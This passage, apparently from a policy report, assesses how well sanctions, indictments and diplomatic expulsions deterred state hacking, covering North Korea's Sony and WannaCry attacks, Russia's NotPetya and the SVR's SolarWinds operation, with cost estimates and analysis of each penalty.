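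None of the three is known to have been arrested. Park was believed to be in North Korea when prosecutors charged him in 2018, according to the Associated Press' *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The three had at times worked in China and Russia, and the charges made travel to other countries riskier for them. The 2021 announcement reported only one agreement to plead guilty, by Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who had laundered money for the hackers and had no reported role in the Sony attack. The FBI also obtained warrants to seize about $1.9 million in stolen cryptocurrency.

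### Why another round of sanctions adds so little

At the House briefing in January 2015, Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, asked how the United States could impose trade sanctions on "a nation where we have no trade". Sung Kim, the State Department's envoy for North Korea, acknowledged that American economic ties with the country were very limited and that financial sanctions worked much better when other countries joined in.

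This is partly because each round of sanctions leaves less for the next to cut off. Suppose a state moves $100 million a year through foreign banks, and a first round scares off the banks that handle $90 million of it. A second round that is just as effective against the remaining banks removes only $9 million, and a third only $900,000. The last channels are also likely to be the hardest to close, because they survived earlier pressure. Glaser called North Korea "a hard target" because it needed only a handful of points of access to the financial system.

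The early rounds of sanctions did hurt North Korea. In 2005 the Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. This tied up only about $25 million, but hundreds of other banks then stopped dealing with North Korea. Royce said the government could not pay its generals, and that a defector had told him a missile programme stopped for lack of hard currency. By 2015 that damage was already done, so threatening to repeat it would have had little force.

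China provided most of North Korea's remaining access to international finance. The new order let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that supported the North Korean government, and Glaser said the department meant to look for them, according to VOA's *US Takes Aim at North Korea's Remaining Financial Links* (2015). But the January list included no banks. Sherman doubted that China would let the United States cut off North Korea's banking entirely, since China was giving the country free oil and money. A penalty heavy enough to matter would therefore have fallen partly on Chinese firms and risked a dispute with Beijing.

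North Korea also had little to gain from restraint. Most of the sanctions on it were a response to its nuclear and missile programmes and would have stayed in place even if it had never hacked anyone again. The sanctions may also have made hacking more attractive, since stolen money is worth more to a government that has trouble earning foreign currency legally.

### What North Korea did next

In 2015, according to the indictment, the hackers broke into another production company, Britain's Mammoth Screen, which was making a drama about a nuclear scientist taken prisoner in North Korea. Prosecutors did not allege that the hackers wiped its computers, and their published summary mentions no later attack on a film company. The hackers may have been wary of another public confrontation, or there may have been fewer films that they objected to.

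Even after being exposed, the hackers reused some of the aliases and accounts from the Sony attack when they sent malicious emails to American defence contractors in 2016 and 2017.

In May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files so the attackers can demand payment). It spread by itself between computers, infected hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries, and seriously disrupted Britain's National Health Service. John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars and possibly billions. This was far more than Sony's reported costs, and most of the victims had done nothing to offend North Korea.

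The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the outbreak. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation, which came with no new sanctions. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, admitted that the United States had little room left to add pressure.

The 2015 sanctions did not stop North Korea's hacking. It continued to steal money and cryptocurrency, and in 2025 American officials were still announcing charges and sanctions, this time over North Koreans who took remote IT jobs at American companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The 2015 sanctions may have discouraged some operations that nobody outside the RGB knows about, but the agency went from attacking one film studio to releasing indiscriminate ransomware in under three years, which suggests it was not much deterred.

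### The case for the response as a precedent

James Lewis of CSIS took a more favourable view in 2016. He saw the response to the Sony hack, the charges against Chinese army officers and the 2015 threat of sanctions as a series that had begun to attach consequences to hacking after years of almost none. On this view, the audience included China, Russia and Iran, which had more to lose than North Korea. The speed of the accusation also suggested to them that American agencies had become better at identifying hackers. As Sillers reported for PBS, a senior official told journalists in January 2015 that the attack had "crossed a threshold" because it was coercive and destructive.

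The response also produced legal tools that the United States could use later. Executive Order 13687 applied only to North Korea, but three months later Obama created the general regime for cyber sanctions. In May 2023 the Treasury cited the RGB's 2015 listing when it sanctioned four more organisations and one person for North Korean hacking, according to SecurityWeek. Order 13687 was not essential, though, because the Treasury listed Park and his employer under a different North Korea order, 13722. It used 13722 again in September 2019 against the Lazarus Group, the hacking team to which prosecutors said Park belonged, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury.

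Lewis warned that the effect of such penalties would wear off unless the United States kept renewing it. The measures against Park were the first US penalties for North Korean hacking since January 2015, more than three and a half years earlier, according to FDD's *U.S. Presses Criminal Charges and Sanctions against North Korean Cyber Operative* (2018). Both the Bangladesh theft and WannaCry had happened in the meantime. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that the quick response to Sony was an exception.

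## NotPetya, 2017: the response to the costliest destructive attack

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, another self-spreading malware began destroying data on computers in Ukraine, and it soon reached more than 60 countries. Researchers named it NotPetya because it resembled a known strain of ransomware called Petya but was different. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, and several governments blamed the GRU. Russia, unlike North Korea, had a large economy with close ties to Europe, so Western governments still had many economic ties they could restrict, but they used very little of that leverage in response to NotPetya.

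### How the malware spread

The hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. They sent out NotPetya through an M.E.Doc update, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), so it could spread without anyone opening a suspicious email. A multinational was exposed if even one Ukrainian office had the program installed.

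NotPetya spread from the first infected machine through a company's network in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw that became public when someone leaked the US National Security Agency's hacking tools. It also collected passwords from the memory of each infected computer and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, but a fully updated computer could still be infected if its administrator's password was in the memory of another infected machine. Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, put the total number of infected computers at about 200,000.

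NotPetya was disguised as ransomware. It displayed a demand for $300 to unlock victims' files, but even those who paid could not recover their data because the hackers had kept no usable key.

The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* names Ukraine's government, banks and energy companies as the main targets and attributes the wider spread to the malware's "indiscriminate design". The Australian Government listed disruption to banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the attack also affected radiation monitors at Chernobyl. It is still unclear whether the GRU wanted to hurt foreign companies that did business in Ukraine or just didn't care if they were hurt.

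### What it cost

The firmest evidence of the losses comes from the companies' own reports. Merck, the American drug maker, told investors it lost about $260 million in sales in 2017. Fox Business' *Merck Swings to Loss as Cyberattack Hurts Sales* also reports $175 million in extra costs in the third quarter alone. FedEx, whose European subsidiary TNT Express was badly hit, estimated that it lost $300 million in one quarter. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million on recovery, according to Segal.

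Some of the harm, such as the disruption to hospitals, did not appear in company accounts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, by then a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The government never published how it reached the figure. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, tried to rebuild the total from public data in a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He reached $4.9 billion, assuming that most victims who had published no figures had lost little.

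Even that sum is uncertain. It includes about $1 billion for FedEx, as estimated by the insurance data firm Verisk, but CIO Dive gives $400 million. It also includes nearly $1.7 billion in insured losses at Merck, several times the lost sales that Merck reported. American prosecutors put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, TNT Express and a large drug company, evidently Merck, at nearly $1 billion. The sum could also be too low, because thousands of small firms never published their losses. The damage certainly ran to billions of dollars, but the $10 billion figure is best read as an official guess.

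Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections, according to the security firm ESET, but probably a small share of the financial loss. The highest estimate of its loss is $560 million, about a twentieth of the supposed world total. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces that estimate to a remark by Ukraine's finance minister, whose "boldest assumption" was a loss of 0.5% of GDP. Most of the loss therefore probably fell on companies in countries that were not at war with Russia and whose governments had strong reasons to respond.

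### The penalties

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days. The Washington Post later reported that the CIA had reached the same conclusion by November 2017. Western governments waited until February 2018 to accuse Russia publicly, and the penalties took much longer.

| Date | Time since the attack | Measure | What else it covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–16 February 2018 | Under 8 months | Six governments blame Russia | Nothing |
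| 15 March 2018 | 8½ months | US sanctions on the GRU and six of its officials | Interference in the 2016 election and other hacking |
| 30 July 2020 | 3 years, 1 month | EU sanctions on the GRU unit responsible | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid |
| 15 October 2020 | Over 3 years, 3 months | US charges against six officers of that unit | Operations in several countries from 2015 to 2019 |
| 26 April 2022 | 4 years, 10 months | US reward of up to $10 million for information on the six | The same operations |

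The six governments were those of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark. Britain said the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Only the White House promised "international consequences", as Segal pointed out. Russia's embassy in London complained that Britain had offered no evidence, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The complaint had some basis, since the governments' statements contained almost no evidence. The prosecutors' account, which named individuals and described their roles, came more than two and a half years later.

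The first penalty came four weeks after the statements. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people. Sixteen of those 24 listings were for the Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts on social media, and the people behind it. Another was for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, over different hacks. The other seven were for the GRU and six of its senior officials, and only the GRU's own entry mentioned NotPetya.

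The United States had already frozen the assets of the GRU and four of those six officials in December 2016 over the election hack, so the only people newly sanctioned in any connection with NotPetya were two GRU officials, Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov. The Treasury did use the 2017 law that threatens secondary sanctions, which may have made some foreign banks and suppliers more careful about dealing with the GRU. The earlier freeze is also evidence about deterrence, because it had been in force for six months when the GRU released NotPetya.

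The EU was slower, partly because its cyber sanctions regime did not exist until May 2019. In April 2018 its governments condemned NotPetya in joint conclusions without naming Russia. The first sanctions listings came in July 2020. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) lists six people and three organisations, including the North Korean and Chinese companies described earlier, and gives the reasons for each. Only Unit 74455, the GRU hacking team that security researchers call Sandworm, was listed for NotPetya. Four of the six people are Russian officers listed for trying to break into the wifi of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague.

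CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones* describes these listings as a sign that the EU was moving from cautious naming and shaming to a bolder approach. That is a fair description of EU diplomacy, but the listing imposed almost no penalty, because a military unit in Moscow is unlikely to keep money in a European bank and a travel ban has no effect on a unit. As usual, the EU also formally left open whether Russia was responsible, even though it had just sanctioned part of the Russian army.

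In October 2020, the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455. Prosecutors alleged that Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin had written parts of NotPetya, and that Anatoliy Kovalev and Artem Ochichenko had worked on other operations in the same conspiracy. Kovalev already faced American charges over the 2016 election, so a second indictment changed little for him.

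In April 2022, the US Department of State's *Rewards for Justice* (2022) offered up to $10 million for information on the six officers. The Record's *US offering $10 million for info on Russian military hackers* reported that informants could use a tip line on the dark web. The offer might make officers distrust their colleagues. But Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and was already under far heavier sanctions, so the reward would have added little to the pressure on the state itself.

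### The expulsions of March 2018

In March 2018 more than 20 governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats and suspected intelligence officers. The expulsions came a month after the NotPetya statements, but they were a response to a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March. The attack poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia and expelled 23 diplomats ten days later. On 26 March the United States ordered out 60 and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle, and its allies expelled smaller numbers on the same day or soon after.

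The governments that expelled Russians cited the poisoning, which also explains the list of countries much better than NotPetya does. Germany, France and Poland had not joined the February statements, but each expelled four Russians. New Zealand had joined the statements but expelled nobody, saying it could find no undeclared Russian intelligence officers to send home.

Russia expelled similar numbers in return, but its intelligence services still lost a good part of their staff in Europe and North America, a greater loss than any they suffered over NotPetya. Governments organised the expulsions in about three weeks, so they were evidently able to punish Russia quickly. They were more willing to do so over an attempted murder with a chemical weapon than over billions of dollars in damage to companies.

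A second set of penalties from that spring was only partly a response to cyber operations. On 6 April the Treasury sanctioned several Russian oligarchs and their companies, including Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Rusal's shares lost about half their value on the next trading day. The Treasury's reasons included "malicious cyber activities", but also Crimea, eastern Ukraine, Syria and attempts to subvert Western democracies. Russia could not have avoided these sanctions by giving up destructive hacking alone, so, like the 2018 tariffs on China, they were a weak deterrent. The price of aluminium also jumped, European manufacturers complained, and the United States lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019 after its main owner gave up control.

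### Russia's losses, and the victims' insurance

There seems to be no public estimate of what the five measures in the table cost Russia, but the direct financial loss was plausibly close to zero. *Cyber sanctions* (Lausberg, 2026) found very little data on assets frozen under the EU's cyber sanctions regime and little evidence that the sanctions had disrupted hackers. As with the earlier indictments, the charges hurt the six officers much more than the state that employs them.

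The only sizeable cost that anyone has estimated is one Russia inflicted on itself, when NotPetya spread to Russian companies including the oil company Rosneft and the country's biggest bank, Sberbank. In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer put Russian victims' losses at about $245 million. NotPetya had cost Maersk and Merck between 0.65% and 1% of yearly revenue, and he applied that range to Rosneft and Sberbank to get at least $880 million. He then took only 20% of that, because both companies had kept operating, and scaled the result up to include about 18 smaller victims.

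Johansmeyer admits that the 20% is arbitrary. The first step is also doubtful, because for Merck he used only the $260 million in lost sales, which he took to be its loss after insurance. The true figure could be a small fraction of $245 million, but it would probably still exceed what the penalties cost.

Russia suffered other harms, but nobody can measure them. Being publicly blamed may have made some governments warier of Russia, though the annexation of Crimea and the election hack had already caused much of that wariness by 2018. Unit 74455 presumably had to replace tools and servers that investigators exposed. Russia may also have faced secret retaliation. According to Segal, the CIA's director, Mike Pompeo, hinted in February 2018 that the United States was responding to Russia's election interference in ways the public might not see. The United States has not disclosed any such response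 to NotPetya.

The companies sought compensation from their insurers. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that covered most causes of damage. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was a weapon of the Russian state and that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". Public attribution had given them an argument for denying victims' claims. Rupp and Paulus later listed this risk among the reasons for governments not to attribute attacks publicly.

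A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that the exclusion was meant for traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers on secret terms in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. Mondelez, the food company, had settled a similar dispute over $100 million in 2022. The losses therefore fell on shareholders and insurers, while Russia paid nothing. Later insurance customers bore some of the losses too. Lloyd's of London, for example, told its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies from March 2023.

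### What Unit 74455 did next

The unit's next major destructive attack came before any Western government had accused Russia over NotPetya. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, where a doping scandal had barred Russians from competing under their own flag. The first joint accusations over NotPetya came six days later, so the Olympics attack isn't evidence that the penalties failed. At most, it shows that eight months without penalties had not made the unit more cautious.

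The unit's conduct in April 2018 is a better test, because by then Russia had faced the statements, the March sanctions and the expulsions. According to the US Department of Justice, the unit sent deceptive emails that month to the British laboratory and the international watchdog investigating the Salisbury poison. This was espionage rather than sabotage, but it targeted the people gathering evidence for the case against Russia.

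The unit also continued its destructive attacks, defacing thousands of Georgian websites and interrupting television broadcasts in October 2019. Britain and the United States blamed the GRU four months later but announced no sanctions. The October 2020 indictment, which included the Georgian attack, was the last notable new penalty for the unit before the invasion of Ukraine.

In April 2022, weeks into the war, Ukrainian officials and ESET said they had stopped an attempt by the unit to cut off power with an updated version of malware it had used in 2016. The unit caused a blackout that October, during a wave of Russian missile strikes, according to the security firm Mandiant. Ukraine's security service also suspects the unit of the December 2023 attack that cut off service from Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers.

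This list excludes the hacking of Ukrainian government systems in the same period, for which the US Department of Justice has charged five officers of a different GRU team, Unit 29155. Once the war had started, threats of cyber sanctions could hardly have deterred Russia. Its government was accepting tens of thousands of casualties and the loss of its largest gas market, so it would not hold back from attacking a power station to keep six officers off a sanctions list.

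The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 would be stronger evidence if Unit 74455 (Sandworm) carried it out, since Poland belongs to NATO and the EU and is not at war with Russia. Hackers hit about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment but failed to cut off power or heat. In January 2026 ESET attributed the destructive malware to Sandworm with medium confidence. A week later Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, instead linked the servers used in the attack to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB. Both attributions point to Russia, but whether Unit 74455 was responsible remains unsettled.

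Chatham House similarly found no public evidence that years of sanctions, charges and disruption had changed Russia's reliance on cyber proxies, the criminals and volunteers who hack on its behalf. These proxies are easier to frighten than serving officers because some want to travel or have money abroad.

### Whether the penalties prevented a second NotPetya

Unit 74455 has not since released anything that spread as widely as NotPetya. A defender of the penalties could argue that they taught the GRU to contain its malware, even if they were never likely to end Russian sabotage. That would be a useful result, and the record is partly consistent with it. The unit's later attacks mostly stayed within the networks or countries it targeted. In the first days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, researchers found a worm there that carried data-wiping malware and looked only for computers on the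 same local network.

The timing weakens this argument, though, because the unit must have built Olympic Destroyer before the first Western accusation. The malware could also spread by itself, but it used passwords stolen from the Olympic network to do so, which largely confined it to that network and its suppliers. If the unit had become more careful, it had done so without being punished.

Russia had other reasons to avoid releasing another worm like NotPetya. A worm that escapes can damage Russian companies, and it alerts defenders around the world. It is also hard to time, so it is poorly suited to an attack coordinated with missiles. The risk to Russian companies can't have been decisive by itself, because a smaller piece of malware called Bad Rabbit, which Britain also attributed to the GRU, hit Russian news organisations in October 2017. The lack of a similar opportunity may matter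 more. NotPetya combined a trusted update channel with a recently leaked flaw that many companies had not yet fixed, and hackers don't often have both.

Luck is also a plausible explanation for the quiet since 2017. Of 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998, only three were offensive operations that cost $800 million or more, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, and NotPetya was the only Russian one of the three. If Russia, with no deterrence, had a 5% chance of causing such an event in any given year, it would still go nine years without one about 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). The absence of another such attack is therefore very weak evidence that anything changed.

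Fear of retaliation may still have restrained Russia in 2022, when uncontrolled malware could have crippled hospitals or power stations in NATO countries and drawn them into the war. But Russia accepted some spillover. An hour before the invasion, its hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, which also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. If Russian commanders held back from something worse, they probably feared war with NATO, which nobody had threatened over NotPetya.

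## SolarWinds, 2020: expulsions and financial sanctions for espionage

In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new bonds directly from the Russian government. It did so partly because of SolarWinds, an operation in which the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, used altered software updates to spy on American agencies and companies. NotPetya had done much more damage but had led to no expulsions or limits on Russia's borrowing. The nearest precedent was the American response to the election hack of 2016.

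### The 2016 election hack and its expulsions

In 2016 GRU officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, then published them under false names. On 29 December President Obama sanctioned the GRU, the FSB, four senior GRU officers and three companies that had supported the GRU's hacking. He also expelled 35 Russian officials, who had 72 hours to leave, and closed two Russian-owned compounds in Maryland and New York.

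The official reasons for the 2016 expulsions were mixed, although they are usually remembered as punishment for the election hack. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) lists the sanctions as a response to the hack, and the expulsions and closures as a response to Russian police and security officers harassing American diplomats. Obama's *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) gives both reasons for all of these measures and adds that the United States would take more, some of them in secret. Russian officials could not have worked out how many of the 35 people expelled would have stayed if the GRU had not interfered in the election.

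Governments usually answer expulsions in kind within days, but President Putin announced the next day that Russia would "not expel anyone," according to the Kremlin's *Statement by the President of Russia* (2016). He said he would wait to see what the Trump administration's policies were, and he invited the American diplomats' children to a New Year party.

Russia responded seven months later, as Congress was passing the 2017 sanctions law. Putin said that American missions in Russia would have to cut 755 staff, leaving 455, the number Russia said it had in the United States. Russia also closed off two embassy properties. The foreign ministry presented the cut as a response to the Senate's vote, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders U.S. Embassy Staff Cuts in Sanctions Retaliation* (2017), while DW's *Russia to expel hundreds of US mission staff* (2017) described it as retaliation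 for the 35 expulsions as well. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador, pointed out that there were fewer than 755 American diplomats in Russia, so many of those losing their jobs would be Russians. The United States then closed Russia's consulate in San Francisco.

The criminal charges took longer still, coming in July 2018, when prosecutors indicted 12 GRU officers on 11 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*. The detailed evidence included phrases that officers had looked up online hours before using them in a blog post by "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. But the officers were in Russia, where U.S. prosecutors could not have them arrested.

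Neither the 2016 sanctions nor the 2018 charges included the SVR, which had also broken into the Democratic Party's network. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike reported two separate groups of Russian hackers there, the GRU and Cozy Bear, which the US government later identified as the SVR. The SVR had apparently read the party's messages without publishing any. Its leaders had therefore seen the GRU punished for publishing stolen emails, while their own agency received no public penalty for stealing them.

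### How the SVR used SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells Orion, a program that manages computer networks. Hackers had got into its systems by January 2019, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They tampered with the system that turns source code into a finished product, without changing the stored code itself. Updates released between March and June 2020 therefore looked genuine but contained a backdoor, a hidden way into any network that installed them. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting the hackers' server, and the hackers then chose which networks to explore.

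Nobody noticed until December 2020, when FireEye investigated a break-in at its own offices and traced it to Orion.

About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered updates, but more than 99% of them seem to have escaped further intrusion. Some never installed the update, and others ran it on machines without internet access. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised, while SolarWinds estimated that the hackers had used the backdoor against fewer than 100 customers. The two counts can differ because the hackers also got into some networks by other routes.

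The US Treasury and Commerce departments were among the first known victims. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) quotes FireEye's list of others, which included consulting, technology and telecoms firms in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats, the hackers also reached agencies involved in foreign affairs and national security. The hackers stole FireEye's tools for simulating attacks on its clients.

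These are natural targets for an intelligence service, and there is no public evidence that the hackers damaged anything. The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which CISA issued with the FBI and two other agencies, called the operation "an intelligence gathering effort". The clean-up was still expensive, because every customer that had installed the update had to check whether the hackers had used it to get in. An early estimate by the risk analysts BitSight and Kovrr put insured losses at $90 million, a small fraction of the cost of NotPetya.

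### The package of 15 April 2021

The four agencies said in January 2021 that the hackers were "likely Russian in origin". The United States formally blamed the SVR on 15 April, four months after the discovery, and Britain joined the accusation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) describes the measures announced that day and the reasons for them.

| Measure | Official reason | Was it a response to SolarWinds? |
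| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the SVR and publishing details of its methods | SolarWinds and other SVR hacking | Yes |
| Sanctions on six technology companies | Support for Russian intelligence services' hacking | Partly |
| Limits on buying new government debt | A range of conduct, including hacking, election interference and violations of other states' territory | Partly |
| Ten expulsions | None given, except that some of the ten worked for intelligence services | Unclear |
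| Sanctions on 32 people and organisations | Interference in the 2020 election and disinformation | No |
| Sanctions on eight people and organisations, with allies | The occupation of Crimea | No |

Only the accusation and the technical advice were clearly about SVR hacking. Even the six sanctioned companies were only loosely linked to the SolarWinds operation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) describes two of them, Pasit and SVA, as doing research for the SVR's hacking. Two more, Neobit and AST, had supported the SVR, the GRU and the FSB. ERA, a military technology park, hosted GRU units, and Positive Technologies, a security firm, had the FSB as a client. The Treasury did not accuse any of the six of taking part in the SolarWinds operation. Its new powers allowed it to sanction a company simply for working in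 Russia's technology sector.

The package did not list the SVR itself for sanctions and included no criminal charges, so the officers who ran the operation lost less than the GRU officers who had hacked the Democrats.

Ashdown (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that the press treated the package as a response to SolarWinds, although officials had described it more broadly. Officials did so because the government was looking at Russia's hacking as a whole, as Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, had said two months earlier. Combining several complaints probably made it easier to justify a heavier penalty, but it also made it harder for Russia to know which penalties it would have avoided by not hacking SolarWinds. The election and Crimea listings would presumably have gone ahead anyway, but nobody outside the US government can say whether the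 debt limits would have.

### What the expulsions cost each side

Russia announced its reply the next day. Rodkiewicz (2021), in *Russian countersanctions against the US*, lists the main measures:

- Russia expelled ten American diplomats.
- It banned American missions from employing Russians or citizens of third countries.
- It capped short-term diplomatic visits at ten people a year and restored Cold War limits on travel within Russia.
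- It banned eight current and former American officials from entering the country and froze any assets they had there.
- It said it would stop organisations funded or controlled by American institutions from working in Russia.

Each country expelled ten diplomats, but the hiring ban left the United States much worse off. Russian missions in America employed only Russians, whereas American missions in Russia relied heavily on local staff. By the end of April the embassy in Moscow was cutting its consular workforce by 75%, according to DW's *US Embassy in Moscow cuts staff and visa services* (2021). In July the State Department said it would have to dismiss 182 local employees and dozens of contractors, Euronews (2021) reported. The United States had lost around twenty times as many staff as it had expelled, though most of them did clerical and support work.

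Rodkiewicz nonetheless judged Russia's response relatively moderate. Russia did not retaliate against American companies, which he attributed to fear of harsher sanctions and to the harm retaliation would have done to Russia's own economy. Russia also had the prospect of a summit, which President Biden had offered Putin two days before the package. Rodkiewicz thought the Kremlin wanted the meeting for prestige, and it took place in Geneva that June.

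The dispute continued in August, when Russia's ambassador complained that the United States had told 24 more diplomats to leave by 3 September, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S., Russia Clash Over Embassy Staff Levels Again* (2021). He called these expulsions too, but the State Department replied that the diplomats' visas were simply expiring.

Governments rarely publish information that would help measure the loss of an expelled intelligence officer. The service loses the officer's contacts and has to train and place a replacement, which is difficult if the host country refuses visas. Larger expulsions do more damage because there may be nobody left to take over the contacts. In November 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, said that European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, of whom MI5 thought over 400 were spies.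 He called it the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history. These expulsions were a response to the invasion of Ukraine and were far larger than any over hacking.

Even a large expulsion mainly affects agents who work in person. The SVR's hackers could work from Russia, so losing colleagues in Washington would not have stopped them. The expulsions might even have given the SVR more reason to use hackers.

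### The rouble and the bond market

Only the package's limits on government debt could have cost the Russian state serious money. From 14 June 2021, American financial institutions could not lend to Russia's finance ministry, central bank or sovereign wealth fund, or buy new bonds directly from them. A ban on buying new foreign-currency bonds had been in force since August 2019, so the main change was to extend it to rouble bonds.

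After news of the planned sanctions leaked a few hours early, the yield on ten-year rouble bonds (the return investors demand, which indicates the government's borrowing costs) rose by 0.27 percentage points. That was the largest jump since March 2020, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Sink Russian Ruble, Bonds as New Sanctions Planned* (2021). The rouble lost as much as 2%.

The fall lasted about a day. Business Recorder reported that the ten-year yield settled at 7.22% that Thursday. Jones, Rao and Arnold wrote in an analysis for Reuters that the rouble had recovered its losses and was heading for its best week of the year, and that bond yields had fallen. The Bank of Russia (2021) later reported that yields on long-dated bonds fell over April as a whole, partly because investors had become less worried about sanctions; they had evidently feared harsher ones.

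The ban left a large gap because American institutions could still buy the same bonds from other investors, as JD Supra's *United States Imposes New Sanctions* explains. A Russian bank could therefore buy them from the government and resell them to American institutions. Foreign investors were also less important than before. According to a Bank of Russia (2021) statement on the day of the sanctions, they held 19.7% of rouble government bonds and had bought only about 10% of the new ones in March.

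A rough calculation shows the possible cost. Russia expected to sell about $37 billion of rouble bonds in 2021, and American investors held nearly 7% of the existing stock, according to the copy of the Reuters analysis in the Lincoln Daily News. Losing all those investors would have removed $2.6 billion of demand, which the reporters called an extreme figure. If this had permanently raised the interest on every new bond by 0.25 percentage points, about the size of the first day's jump, Russia would have paid an extra $92.5 million a year on the bonds it sold in 2021. The government's yearly revenue was hundreds of billions of dollars. Yields came back down, so the true cost was probably lower.

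The measure may have hurt Russia more as a warning than through its direct effects. Foreign investors had been leaving the market before April, partly because they feared this kind of sanction. Jones and colleagues argued that by restricting Russia's main source of borrowing, the United States had crossed a line that could have serious consequences later. Stronger sanctions followed before this could be tested. In February 2022 the United States barred American institutions from buying Russian government bonds issued after 1 March, even from other investors. Days later, after the invasion, it froze the central bank's reserves, which made the 2021 limits almost irrelevant.

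### What happened to Positive Technologies

Positive Technologies was the best known of the six companies, with foreign clients and a reputation for finding flaws in other firms' products. It ran large security conferences, which the Treasury said the FSB and GRU used for recruiting. The company denied wrongdoing. Microsoft dropped it from a programme that gives security firms early notice of software flaws, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List later in 2021.

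Its sales grew anyway, from about 5.6 billion roubles in 2020 to about 7.1 billion in 2021, and it listed its shares on the Moscow exchange in December 2021. The listing shows that the sanctions did not deter Russian investors. It doesn't prove that the company could have financed itself easily, because existing owners sold some of their stock and the company raised no new money.

Revenue then reached about 13.8 billion roubles in 2022 and 22.2 billion in 2023, largely because of the war. Western competitors left Russia after the invasion, and the government ordered state bodies to stop using security products from "unfriendly" countries. The 2021 result is a better guide to the effect of the sanctions alone, and it suggests that a company with most of its customers at home can get by without the American market. The sanctions probably ended the sanctioned company's hopes of becoming an international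 business. A company that expected to make most of its money abroad would have suffered much more, and might have thought harder before taking the FSB as a client.

### What the SVR did next

In late May 2021, less than six weeks after the package, the SVR took over an email marketing account belonging to the US government's aid agency. According to Microsoft, it used the account to send malicious messages to about 3,000 addresses at more than 150 organisations, many of them involved in aid and human rights work.

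The same month, the SVR began a campaign against technology resellers, companies that set up and manage cloud services for other businesses. Like the service providers that APT10 had hacked, resellers offered a way into many customers' systems at once. In October Microsoft said it had warned more than 140 resellers and service providers since May, and believed that the hackers had got into as many as 14. Between July and mid-October it had told 609 customers about 22,868 attempted attacks by the SVR. In the previous three years it had sent about 20,500 such warnings about hackers from all states combined. Very few of the SVR's attempts succeeded, and the high count may partly reflect cruder methods, but the agency had clearly not become more cautious.

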